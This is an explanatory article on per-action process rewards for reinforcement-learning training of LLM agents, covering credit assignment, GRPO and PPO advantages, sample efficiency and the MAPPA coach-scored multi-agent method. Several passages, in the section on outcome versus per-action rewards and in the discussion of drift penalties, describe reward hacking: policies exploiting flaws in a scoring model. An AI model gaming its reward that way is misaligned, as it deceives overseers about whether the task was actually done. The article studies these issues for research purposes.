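# Per-action process rewards for training LLM agents: credit assignment, sample efficiency and generalisation

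## What is a per-action process reward, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A per-action process reward is a score for a single action by an AI agent, rather than for the whole attempt once the task is over. Researchers use these rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a score for how well it went, and adjusts to score higher. Agents that run on large language models (LLMs) often work for dozens of steps, and sometimes in teams, before anyone can tell whether they succeeded. Per-action rewards address the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out how much each action, or each agent, contributed to the result.

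### Agents, actions and trajectories

An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop. The model receives a description of the task and writes an output, which may contain a tool call, such as a block of Python code. A program outside the model executes the call and adds the result or error message to the model's next input. Then the model writes again. Each complete output, including any tool call, is an *action*. The system that responds to the action, such as a code sandbox, file system or web page, is the *environment*. The full record of one attempt at the task, including every action and response, is a *trajectory*, or *rollout*.

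Agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for LLMs. In one software-engineering set-up that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reasoning model uses perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 tokens on a hard competition mathematics problem, all in a single answer without interruption from an environment.

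In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, for example, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) used a method they named MAPPA to train a team of three agents on data-science tasks. Each task supplies a table of training data and a table of test data, and the agents have to make predictions on the test data. They work one after the other and pass files through a shared workspace. All three start as copies of the same small model, Qwen3-4B, but each agent's weights are trained separately.

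| Agent | Turns allowed | Files it needs | Files it must save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Engineer | up to 3 | train.csv, test.csv | X_train.pkl, y_train.pkl, X_test.pkl |
| Modeler | up to 5 | X_train.pkl, y_train.pkl | model.pkl |
| Analyst | up to 2 | model.pkl, X_test.pkl, test.csv | submission.csv |

Now suppose that the Data Engineer cleans both tables but saves only the training files. The Modeler needs only those files, so it trains and saves a good model. The Analyst then tries to load X_test.pkl, gets a file-not-found error, and produces no submission, so the run fails. The error appears in the Analyst's turn, but the Data Engineer made the mistake several turns earlier. Li and his co-authors evidently expected this failure, since their prompt for the Data Engineer includes a warning in capital letters that it must save X_test.pkl.

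### How a score changes the model

The model under training is the *policy*: a rule, fixed by the model's weights, that gives every possible action a probability. Training goes round in a cycle. The policy produces a batch of trajectories, a checker or another model scores them, and an optimiser changes the weights slightly so that the better actions become more probable. The changed policy then produces fresh trajectories. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of the direction in which the weights should move, the *policy gradient*:

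$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\right]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$. The state $s_t$ is the text in the agent's context at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it took there, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that action. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes the action more probable. $\hat A_t$ is the estimated *advantage*, which is how much better the action did than some baseline. $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the sampled steps, and $\hat g$ is the resulting direction in weight space.

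Credit assignment depends almost entirely on the advantage $\hat A_t$. A positive advantage raises the probability of the action, a negative one lowers it, and its magnitude determines how strongly. An action's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its many tokens, so a single positive advantage for the action pushes up the probability of every token in it, including poorly chosen ones.

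Training methods differ in how they estimate the advantage. The simplest recipe now in wide use is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy makes $G$ attempts at the same task, attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the advantage is

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The step index $t$ appears only on the left side of the equation, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each token in the successful attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each token in the other three gets about −0.58.

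*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO). LLM developers use PPO with a second network, the *critic* or value function, which predicts from any point in a trajectory how much reward is still to come. An action gets a positive advantage if it leaves the prospects better than the critic had predicted, so different tokens can get different advantages even if the only reward arrives at the end. *DeepSeekMath* points out two major drawbacks: the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make its predictions accurate at every token when only the last token carries a reward. PPO also introduced *clipping*, which removes the incentive to push an action's probability far from its old value in one update. GRPO and REINFORCE++ both keep clipping.

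Like GRPO, REINFORCE++ drops the critic, but it computes the mean and standard deviation over the whole training batch, typically 1,024 samples or more, instead of over the four or eight attempts at one task. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *REINFORCE++* that a standard deviation from so few attempts is noisy and biases the estimate. When the attempts score almost the same, dividing by a standard deviation near zero also inflates trivial differences. On mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had to solve with Python, a variant of their method averaged 24.1% across several competitions, slightly ahead of GRPO at 22.6% and PPO at 21.9%. MAPPA also uses REINFORCE++, because in a team of agents two runs of the same task give the Modeler different inputs, so their scores can't be compared like for like.

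Changing the normalisation is not enough by itself to distinguish good actions from bad ones. With a single reward at the end of a trajectory, REINFORCE++ treats the actions nearly as uniformly as GRPO does, so Zhang classes it as adding no new way to divide credit. To credit actions differently according to their quality, the training method needs either a critic or a more detailed reward.

### One reward for the result, or one for each action

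An *outcome reward* is a single score for the final result of a trajectory, such as whether the answer matches the key or the program passes its tests. It is easy to compute wherever a rule can check the result, and remains common for agents. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which both train models to use tools in mathematics, give each trajectory one reward and compute the advantage from it.

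A *per-action process reward* gives each action in a trajectory its own score, whatever the score's source. The model that assigns the scores (the *scoring model*) can be a general-purpose LLM prompted for the task or a network trained for it, called a *process reward model*. MAPPA uses a prompted general-purpose LLM, which it calls the *coach*. The coach's prompt contains the agent's role, input and action, along with any tool results, and the coach replies with a score from 0 to 10.

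In the failed data-science run, an outcome reward gives every action the same bad result. If other attempts at the task went better, GRPO penalises the Modeler's sound work as much as the Data Engineer's omission. A scoring model might instead give the Data Engineer's last action a 2 and the Modeler's training step an 8 (the numbers are invented). These scores must then be converted into advantages. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO that does this, using a process reward model to score each step of a solution. It normalises the scores, then sets each token's advantage to their sum from the token's own step to the end. This sum, called the *return-to-go*, leaves out earlier rewards because an action cannot affect what came before it. MAPPA also sums rewards in this way.

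Per-action rewards give more detailed feedback than outcome rewards but may be less reliable. Even a crude check can judge a final answer correctly, whereas the score for an intermediate action is usually an estimate of how useful that action was. If the estimate has a systematic flaw, training will reinforce actions that exploit it, because they raise the score. Raising the measured reward without doing the intended task any better is called *reward hacking*. It also happens with outcome rewards, but a model that scores every action creates more opportunities for it.

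Marvin Minsky named the credit assignment problem in 1961, long before LLMs. A game of chess involves a vast number of decisions but ends in a single win or loss, and he observed that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only where the decisions are nearly independent. For harder problems, he thought success would need a local definition, which is close to the idea of a process reward. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, applied the idea to mathematics. They had people label 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a reward model on the labels. Picking the solution this model rated highest among many samples gave a correct one for 78% of 500 test problems, well ahead of a reward model trained only on final answers. Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues, on primary-school arithmetic,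 had found that the two kinds of supervision performed about equally well. Both results need care when applied to agent training, especially the 2023 one, because Lightman's team compared reward models and deliberately did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. The move to agents came mostly in 2025 and 2026. Of the 56 methods that Zhang counts as core work on credit assignment between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 concern agents wholly or partly and another 4 concern teams of agents. The Chinese company MiniMax also used process-level rewards to train its M2.5 model, on a system that, according to MiniMax's *Forge*, handled contexts of up to 200,000 tokens.

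### Which moment, which agent, and in what units

Credit assignment in a team means working out both which turn in the run mattered and which agent mattered. With a single agent that takes sixty turns, only the turn is in question. If each member of a team acts only once, identifying the agent also identifies the turn. The data-science team shares up to ten turns among three agents, so an agent can act more than once, and identifying the agent does not always identify the turn.

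In the failed run, the agent at fault is fairly easy to identify, because the workspace holds no X_test.pkl and only the Data Engineer had instructions to save one. It is harder to say which turn was at fault, because the error is an omission and the Data Engineer had up to three turns in which to avoid it. It could be the first turn, when its code left out the test table, or the last, when it finished without checking. One way to make the question exact is *counterfactual credit*, which measures how much the expected result changes when one action or agent is replaced and the rest of the run is played out again. Saving the missing file in the last turn would probably rescue the run, but having the Modeler choose a different algorithm would not. Zhang cautions that the answer depends on what replaces the action and on how the rest of the run then unfolds, and this applies to every scoring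 model. Until someone has compared a judge's scores with such replays, the scores are a stand-in for causal credit and may not track it.

The three main units for assigning credit are the trajectory, the action and the token. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every action in a trajectory the same credit, while PPO's critic can give each token, or word fragment, its own. Per-action rewards can score the Data Engineer's second turn differently from its third, but a buggy line of code gets the same score as the correct lines in the same turn. The software-engineering example above has 131,000 tokens over 64 turns, so an action and the reply to it average about 2,000 tokens. Zhang describes the agent's problem as finding the responsible turn and then the responsible tokens within it, and a per-action reward addresses only the first part.

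### What "sample efficiency" can mean

Advocates of per-action rewards promise better credit assignment and also *sample efficiency*, meaning more improvement from the same amount of experience. Papers measure experience in at least four different units, so a claim of sample efficiency means little unless it specifies the unit.

Li and colleagues are mostly concerned with efficiency per rollout. A full run of a team of agents can take minutes or even hours and yields a single outcome reward, whereas per-action scoring yields one score for each action. A failed run of ten actions therefore produces ten scores instead of one zero. But if all ten scores repeat the same guess about the final result, they carry hardly more information than one. Only an experiment can show whether per-action scores reduce the number of runs needed for training.

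Efficiency per update measures how much the policy improves with each weight update. Batch size distorts comparisons between methods, since one that uses 64 trajectories per update may look better by this measure than one that uses 16, even if it improves no more per trajectory.

Efficiency per label measures how well a method uses human judgements or known correct answers. Lightman and colleagues estimated that labelling mainly the wrong solutions that a reward model scored highly was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. This figure compares two ways of choosing what to label, both using process supervision, though people sometimes mistake it for an advantage of process over outcome supervision. MAPPA needs fewer labels because its coach judges most actions without a known correct answer, and only the last agent's last action comes with one.

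Finally, efficiency can be measured per unit of total compute, including the compute used by the scoring model. In MAPPA's mathematics experiments, each rollout required about three to nine calls to the scoring model, called the coach, at two to five seconds a call. These calls were the main bottleneck in training runs of 8 to 12 hours. A method can therefore need fewer rollouts than another and still use more compute in total.

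## Why does one final reward say so little about individual actions?

Training on the final result alone reinforces the right actions on average, because over enough runs, good actions appear in more successful attempts than bad ones do. But this takes many runs, because the score attached to one action also reflects every other action the agent took in that run. When a run is long, the combined effect of the other actions obscures the effect of that one.

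### A toy case

Suppose that an agent takes $T$ actions, none of which affects another. Each action is good ($x_t = +1$) or bad ($x_t = -1$) with equal chance, and adds $x_t/T$ to the final reward $R$. The update signal for action $t$ is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by the reward that training credits to it. For a policy that is undecided between the two options, the gradient is simply $x_t$, in suitable units. If training credits the action with the full outcome, the signal is

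$$x_t R = \frac{1}{T}\Big(1 + \sum_{s \neq t} x_t x_s\Big)$$

The 1 inside the brackets is the action's own contribution, since $x_t^2 = 1$. The sum has $T-1$ terms, one for each other action, and each term is +1 or −1 with equal chance. These terms average to zero, so the mean signal is $1/T$, which is the action's true worth. But each term adds $1/T^2$ to the variance, for a total of $(T-1)/T^2$.

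Accurate per-action rewards shorten that sum. If training uses the return-to-go, only the later actions remain in the sum, and the variance falls to $(T-t)/T^2$. If training uses only the action's own reward, the signal is $1/T$ in every run and the variance is zero.

| Reward credited to action $t$ | Mean | Variance | Noise ÷ signal, $T=10$ | Noise ÷ signal, $T=101$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full outcome | $1/T$ | $(T-1)/T^2$ | 3 | 10 |
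| Return-to-go, action near the middle | $1/T$ | $(T-t)/T^2$ | 2.2 ($t=5$) | 7.1 ($t=51$) |
| The action's own reward | $1/T$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten actions, the full outcome gives a signal of 0.1 and noise, measured as the standard deviation, of 0.3. With 101 actions, the signal is about 0.0099 and the noise about 0.099. Averaging the noise down to half the signal takes 36 runs with ten actions and 400 with 101. Using the return-to-go leaves the noise unchanged for the first action and removes all of it for the last. Across the whole run it halves the variance, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. GRPO's normalisation doesn't help, because the mean reward is already zero and dividing by the standard deviation scales signal and noise equally.

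*ToolVerse* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, makes the same split for real step rewards. If the state and action fully determine the immediate reward, all the variance in the return-to-go comes from later steps. To reduce this variance, *ToolVerse* multiplies later rewards by a factor below 1, but this also gives an action less credit for benefits that arrive late.

The toy example leaves out delayed benefits. When the Data Engineer saves X_test.pkl, the benefit comes only when the Analyst loads the file several turns later. A reward for immediate effects would miss this, so the bottom row of the table, which seems to have no drawback, would be consistently wrong. The toy example also leaves out interactions between actions. In the data-science team, the Modeler's choice of algorithm is worth nothing if the test file is missing, so its contribution depends on what a teammate did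 rather than being a fixed $1/T$.

Finally, the toy example assumes that we know the true reward for each action. If a scoring model instead mislabels a random 20% of actions, scoring good ones as bad and bad ones as good, the mean signal from the action's own score drops to $0.6/T$ and the noise rises to $0.8/T$. The noise-to-signal ratio is then about 1.3, which is still much better than 3 or 10 and doesn't get worse as the run gets longer. Random mistakes are therefore quite tolerable, unlike the systematic flaws that lead to reward hacking.

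### Long runs, few decisions

Real agent runs differ from single answers in length, to begin with. Zhang gives these typical ranges:

| Setting | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Simulated household tasks and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
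| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Average run length varies a good deal between papers. The runs in *Interlock* (2026) averaged 27.6 turns, 42.1 tool calls and about 84,000 tokens, and one in twenty exceeded 171,000 tokens. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), runs under GRPO averaged 52 turns but only about 32,000 tokens. Failed runs were longer than successful ones (roughly 35,000 tokens versus 25,000), so much of the training text came with only a low final reward. At the extreme, one coding session in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) took the agent more than 1,000 steps.

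*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) argues that how well outcome rewards work depends on the *decision density* $\rho$, the fraction of turns where the agent's choice of action affects the final result, rather than on the length of the run. Many turns are routine, meaning that the final result is equally likely whichever action the agent picks. For example, a coding agent that has decided to look at the test failures can run the whole test suite, run one failing test or open a saved log, and its chance of fixing the bug is about the same. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, instead links the problem to length, and describes outcome rewards getting worse on longer runs as a pattern across the whole field, in evaluation as well as training.

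A single score for the whole trajectory makes routine actions more likely after lucky runs and less likely after unlucky ones. These changes cancel on average, so they teach the policy nothing, but each one adds noise to the update. A perfect per-turn advantage would be zero on routine turns. Pernot and Retault prove, under stated assumptions, that the signal-to-noise ratio of such per-turn credit exceeds that of trajectory-level credit by a factor that grows as $\rho^{-1/2}$, where $\rho$ is the share of turns that are decisive. They tested this in an artificial maze of doors, where they could set $\rho$ exactly. Per-turn credit had a signal-to-noise ratio 2.3 times as high as trajectory-level credit when there were no routine turns, and 17.4 times as high when there were 50 routine turns for every decisive one.

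At the lowest density, trajectory-level credit needed about twice as many training steps as per-turn credit to reach the target, and with no routine turns the two methods needed about the same number. The twofold speed-up was much smaller than the 17-fold reduction in gradient noise, so a paper that reports lower variance has not shown that learning is comparably faster. The policy in these tests was a small transformer, and the study did not measure the decision density of a real LLM agent. The theory also implies that the advantage of per-turn credit levels off once the variance of the errors in that credit exceeds $\rho$, so scoring models most need to be accurate in tasks where few actions affect the outcome.

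There is some evidence from LLM agents that training on routine actions doesn't help. *CARL* (2025) uses the policy's uncertainty to identify critical states and updates only on the actions taken there. In its ablation, this did better than updating on every action.

Long runs also make the baseline that GRPO subtracts less accurate. The group mean estimates the chance of success from the starting state, but GRPO uses it at every later turn too. As an invented example, suppose that an agent succeeds 25% of the time overall but 80% of the time once a search has found the right document. In a successful run, every action after the search gets a raw advantage of 0.75, although the outcome was only 0.2 better than expected at that point. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the extra variance grows with the square of the gap between the baseline in use and the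 best one. In the paper's experiment with a search agent, the mismatch between GRPO's fixed baseline and the actual chance of success could become increasingly severe as the agent was allowed more turns. The paper also notes that, in extreme cases, a fixed baseline can be worse than none.

The agent also can't see all of its environment. An agent that queries a database sees only the results of its query, and the Modeler doesn't know whether X_test.pkl exists unless it lists the folder. Web pages change and servers time out, so the same action after the same text can lead to different results. This adds noise to the outcome and makes it harder to define a bad action. Zhang distinguishes between a poor decision, a sensible decision made without some crucial fact, and an action meant to find that fact out, but all three get the same final reward if the run fails.

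None of this gives a formula for calculating the noise from the number of turns. Zhang warns that the variance follows no "universal horizon-only multiplier", because it also depends on the baseline, the mix of trajectories and how the gradients of different actions correlate. That warning also applies to the survey's own estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse at 100 turns than for a single answer. Jiang and colleagues write that the variance of an action's return can grow exponentially with the number of turns. This can't be true for the pass-or-fail rewards they study, since the variance of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 never exceeds 0.25, although the signal can still shrink. *SocialRL* (2026), which analyses training on dialogues, finds that under certain conditions the gradient variance of both PPO and GRPO rises with the number of turns, but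 the relative gap between them may widen, narrow or stay the same. The ratio of $\sqrt{T-1}$ in the toy example is also specific to that example.

### When every attempt gets the same result

GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same task, so even without noise, it learns nothing when all the attempts fail or all succeed. In both cases each reward equals the group mean, which makes every advantage zero. Eight failed runs of fifty turns each then contribute nothing, even if one was a single action away from succeeding.

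How often this happens depends on the success rate $p$ and the group size $n$. If attempts succeed independently, all $n$ of them succeed with probability $p^n$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. What remains is the chance of a mixed group:

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate this in *Explore More, Drift Less* for a hard task with $p = 0.05$. A group of 8 is mixed 34% of the time, and a group of 32 is mixed 81% of the time. The formula is symmetrical, so the figures are the same for a task that the agent has nearly mastered, with $p = 0.95$. A group can therefore provide no training signal both early in training, when the agent usually fails, and late in training, when it usually succeeds.

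Even a group with both successes and failures can give a poor training signal. A single success among $n$ attempts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$, while each failure gets $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$. In a group of 32, these are about +5.6 and −0.18, so one lucky run dominates the update.

Silent groups are common. In a GRPO run on competition mathematics with groups of 8, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found groups with identical rewards in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups were silent at the worst point of training. *EP-GRPO* used single-answer problems, but *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes the same trend in agents that operate phone apps. As the policy becomes more predictable, it gets a given task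 right every time or wrong every time.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward and replaces them with groups from new tasks until the batch is full. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that by then DAPO has already spent the compute to generate the discarded rollouts. REINFORCE++ instead normalises over the whole batch, which gives a group of failed rollouts a negative advantage rather than zero, but still penalises all their actions equally.

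Per-action scores can help when every run in a group fails, because failed runs can still differ in how good their steps were. *TRCA* (2026), a method for scoring the steps of long tasks, sets the outcome advantage of a uniform group to zero and takes most of the training signal from the step scores. Pu and colleagues prefer larger groups, arguing that partial credit may reward progress in the wrong direction. Using outcome rewards alone, they trained an agent that reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks. A larger group makes a particular hard task more likely to contribute some signal, but it uses rollouts that could go to other tasks. At $p = 0.05$, one group of 32 yields 0.81 mixed groups on average, while the same 32 rollouts split evenly over four equally hard tasks yield 1.35.

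### The echo trap

A shrinking spread of rewards can also be an early sign of collapse. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models on a gambling task, a box-pushing puzzle, a slippery grid called Frozen Lake and a simulated shopping site, with 16 attempts per task and at most five turns per attempt. On the gambling task and the puzzle, performance improved and then collapsed. The models' reasoning on the gambling task was varied early in training, but by the end they were repeating one fixed template, a pattern the paper calls the *echo trap*. On Frozen Lake under PPO, the spread of rewards dropped sharply around step 40, while the average reward held up until about step 90. Recovery became unlikely after sudden spikes in the size of the gradient.

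People often cite the echo trap as proof of what coarse credit does to agents, which is more than the experiment supports. On the gambling task and the puzzle, PPO collapsed too, only later, despite the finer credit from its critic. The gambling task lasts only one turn, so a long trajectory can't be the reason there. The shopping site, the most realistic of the four, didn't collapse at all. Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards did help: under PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top half avoided the collapse entirely. Zhang accordingly treats the echo trap as one study's evidence of a failure mode, with no general law behind it. (Zhang also credits *RAGEN* with the software-engineering averages of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens mentioned earlier. Runs of at most five turns can't have produced those, so their true source is unclear.)

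*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, suggests a mechanism. A training objective usually contains terms besides the reward, such as a penalty for drifting away from a reference model and a bonus for varied output. The team sorted tasks into six groups by how much the rewards varied between attempts. The reward's contribution to the gradient grew steadily with that variation, while the contribution of the other terms was the same in every group. So when all attempts at a task score alike, the weights still change, but nearly all of the change comes from terms that take no account of the task. The models' reasoning continued to look varied for any one input but depended less and less on the input.

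### Does GRPO already contain a process reward?

Sullivan and Koller (2025) challenge much of the above in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. They prove that GRPO with an outcome reward is mathematically the same as training with a certain process reward. If several attempts begin with identical tokens, the implied reward for that shared opening is the average outcome of those attempts.

GRPO does treat some actions differently according to how well they tend to turn out. In the earlier group of four attempts, the one success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. Suppose the successful attempt and one failed attempt begin with the same action. GRPO pushes that action up by 1.73 in one attempt and down by 0.58 in the other, an average of +0.58 per attempt. A process reward would give the same result. The action led to success half the time, so its reward would be 0.5,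 and subtracting the group mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 also gives +0.58. Because the action's tokens and context are the same in both attempts, their gradients are the same too, so the two separate pushes add up to the same update as giving the action +0.58 in each attempt.

The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight in the loss and that training makes only one update per batch, which makes clipping irrelevant. Both are common choices. The implied process reward differs from the outcome reward only when attempts share an opening. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using groups of six attempts, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared opening. However, two answers that begin with the same word are enough to count as sharing one. The share of tokens inside a common opening is more informative,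 and it rose substantially during training.

The implied reward also has a flaw. A shared opening counts once for every attempt that contains it, so if most of those attempts fail, GRPO can make the opening of the best answer in the group less likely. Dividing the opening's contribution by the number of attempts that share it reduces the problem. Models trained this way beat those trained with ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, and reached a higher validation accuracy in less than half the training steps. All the models had 1 or 1.5 billion parameters, and none was an agent.

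For long agent runs, the result changes little. It is an equality that describes what GRPO already does, so it can't make GRPO less noisy. Once an attempt diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens get the plain outcome reward. In the toy case, a run in a group of eight shares on average only about its first three actions with its closest match, whether it takes 10 actions or 101. Real agents choose from far more than two options and write many tokens per turn, and a tool's reply can differ even when the call is identical, so their attempts probably diverge sooner, often within the first turn. Where attempts overlap, the implied process reward may be the average of just two or three results. If every attempt fails, each shared opening has the same average as the group, zero, so the implied process reward provides no signal either.

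## How does a coach's score become a change in the model's weights?

Scoring every action lets the model learn even when every attempt at a task fails. MAPPA turns each score into a weight change in five steps: it rescales the score, applies a penalty for drifting from the original model, sums over later actions, normalises over the batch, and makes a clipped gradient update. All five steps are standard, but together they can reinforce an action that the coach gave a low score.

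### What the coach scores, and by what rules

In the data-science experiments, each training step begins with the team of agents attempting 16 tasks twice each, which produces 32 runs of up to ten actions. The training program sends the coach a separate request for every action. Each request contains the agent's role, input, action and tool results, along with a list of the files that earlier agents saved. The coach has no memory of earlier requests, so it can't check whether it has been scoring one kind of task more generously than another. A follow-up, *Agent-as-a-Coach*, gives the coach a lasting memory and running statistics on its own scores.

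The coach's score out of 10 becomes a reward between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues found that asking for a number out of 10 worked better than asking for a decimal, probably because LLMs have read many ratings like "7 out of 10" and few like 0.305. The prompt for data-science tasks sets out these bands:

| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 10 | The agent exceeded expectations |
| 8–9 | The code ran, all required files exist, the method is sound |
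| 6–7 | The code ran and saved most files, with minor issues |
| 4–5 | The agent tried, but its code had errors |
| 2–3 | The code crashed because of failures upstream |
| 0–1 | No useful output |

The prompt also has rules for assigning blame. The Data Engineer is at fault if X_test.pkl is missing, and the Modeler is at fault if model.pkl is missing. The Analyst is at fault if both files exist and its code still crashes. A blog post about MAPPA, *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*, applies these rules to the run in which the Data Engineer never saves X_test.pkl. The Data Engineer gets a 3 and the Modeler gets an 8. The Analyst, which correctly tried to load the file, gets a 6.

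Those scores are sensible, but they don't follow from the bands. The Data Engineer's code ran and saved two of its three files, which fits the 6–7 band. The Analyst's code crashed because of a failure upstream, which earns a 2 or 3 under the bands. A coach that followed the bands literally would penalise the wrong agent. The good result in the blog post depends on the coach giving the blame rules priority over the bands, and a weaker model might do that less reliably.

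The coach uses ground truth only at the last action of the last agent. In the mathematics experiments, the last agent is a Verifier that gives the team's final answer, and the coach marks this answer as correct or incorrect as well as scoring the action. In data science, the coach receives either the quality metrics for the Analyst's submission or an error stating that there are no predictions. The prompt's instructions for tracing a failure to its root cause start from that error. If the coach sees the error only with the Analyst's last action, it can use those instructions to avoid blaming the Analyst, but not to lower the Data Engineer's score. The Data Engineer's score of 3 must then come from a simpler check of its output against the list of files it must save. The blog post presents this as an advantage, because the coach only has to look at what each agent produced and needs no counterfactual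 reasoning.

A checklist works well for a missing file, but the coach has to read the code to find the many faults that aren't on any list. It sometimes succeeds. On a stroke-prediction task, a Data Engineer listed the table's columns before adding two new features, so the next step dropped both features without raising an error. The coach found the bug and gave the action 0.6 on the rescaled range. Its critique explained the bug and how to fix it, but the training algorithm receives only the score. Li and colleagues suggest that a coach could also write a corrected action for the agent to imitate, which MAPPA does not yet do.

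When metrics are available, they cap the Analyst's score. For classification, the cap depends on ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones and is 0.5 for random guessing. The cap is 9 if ROC-AUC is at least 0.85 and 3 if it is below 0.55. For regression, the cap falls from 9 to 4 as the typical error grows from under 10% of the range of values to over 50%. The coach uses its judgement to choose a score up to the cap. In one example from the blog post, a classifier was 89% accurate, but its F1 score, which reflects how well it finds the positive cases, was only 23%. The coach gave it a 4, inferring that the model wasn't learning the real pattern, even though the average of the two numbers, 56%, looks tolerable.

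The caps apply to the Analyst, which has the least influence on the metrics, and not to the Modeler. The Analyst mainly loads and runs a model, while the Data Engineer and the Modeler make the choices that determine ROC-AUC. If the Modeler produces a poor classifier with a ROC-AUC of 0.6, the Analyst can't score above 4 even if it does its own job perfectly.

### From the score to the update

The first change to the rescaled score $r_t^{\text{coach}}$ is a penalty for drift:

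$$r_t = r_t^{\text{coach}} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \beta = 0.01$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The program computes it token by token. If the per-token values for one action add up to 5, the policy gives that text about 150 times the probability that the original model would, and the penalty is 0.05, or half a point on the coach's scale. The penalty discourages the agents from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

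The program then computes each action's return-to-go:

$$G_t = \sum_{\tau \ge t} r_\tau$$

Li and colleagues use no discount, so a reward several turns later counts as much as an immediate one. Suppose the Data Engineer takes three turns and the coach scores them 7, 7 and 3, with the third marked down because it ends without the test file. Leaving out the penalty for drift, the returns-to-go are 1.7, 1.0 and 0.3. If the third turn had scored 9, they would have been 2.3, 1.6 and 0.9. Every turn's return is therefore 0.6 lower because of a mistake the coach attributed to the third. Summing the rewards allows for the possibility that the earlier turns led to the mistake, but it also assigns blame less precisely than the coach's scores did.

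Next comes normalisation, which turns the sum into an advantage:

$$\hat A_t = \frac{G_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns-to-go of every action by every agent in the batch. The effect of a given score from the coach therefore depends on the rest of the batch. A 6 may make an action more probable in a batch of poor runs and less probable in a batch of good ones.

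The last step is PPO's clipped loss, which the optimiser minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,\hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the agent took it. It starts at 1, where minimising the loss follows the ordinary policy gradient. The gradient vanishes once the ratio exceeds 1.2 if the advantage is positive, or drops below 0.8 if the advantage is negative. Li and colleagues consider this limit especially important for teams, because instability in one agent can spread to the agents after it.

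Each advantage changes only the weights of the agent that took the action, so a bad turn by the Data Engineer can't directly damage what the Modeler has learned. Over time, the three copies of Qwen3-4B can specialise. Runs differ in their number of turns, so the parallel workers can end up with different numbers of samples, which would make the synchronised update hang. To prevent this, the program cuts every worker's samples down to the smallest count, which can discard actions that the coach has already scored.

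### One agent's scores, or the whole team's?

The formula for $G_t$ doesn't specify whose later actions count. According to the paper's main text, the sum carries downstream rewards back to earlier actions, which suggests that in a three-agent pipeline the Data Engineer's sum includes the Modeler's and the Analyst's scores. But according to the appendix, this happens "within each agent's trajectory". The appendix's code excerpts cover the routing of actions to agents and the normalisation, but not the sum. MAPPA's code extends the framework that Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *MARTI*, which allocates rewards centrally and then sends each agent's trajectories and rewards to that agent's own trainer. This is compatible with both readings. The appendix passage is more specific than the main text, so MAPPA probably sums within each agent.

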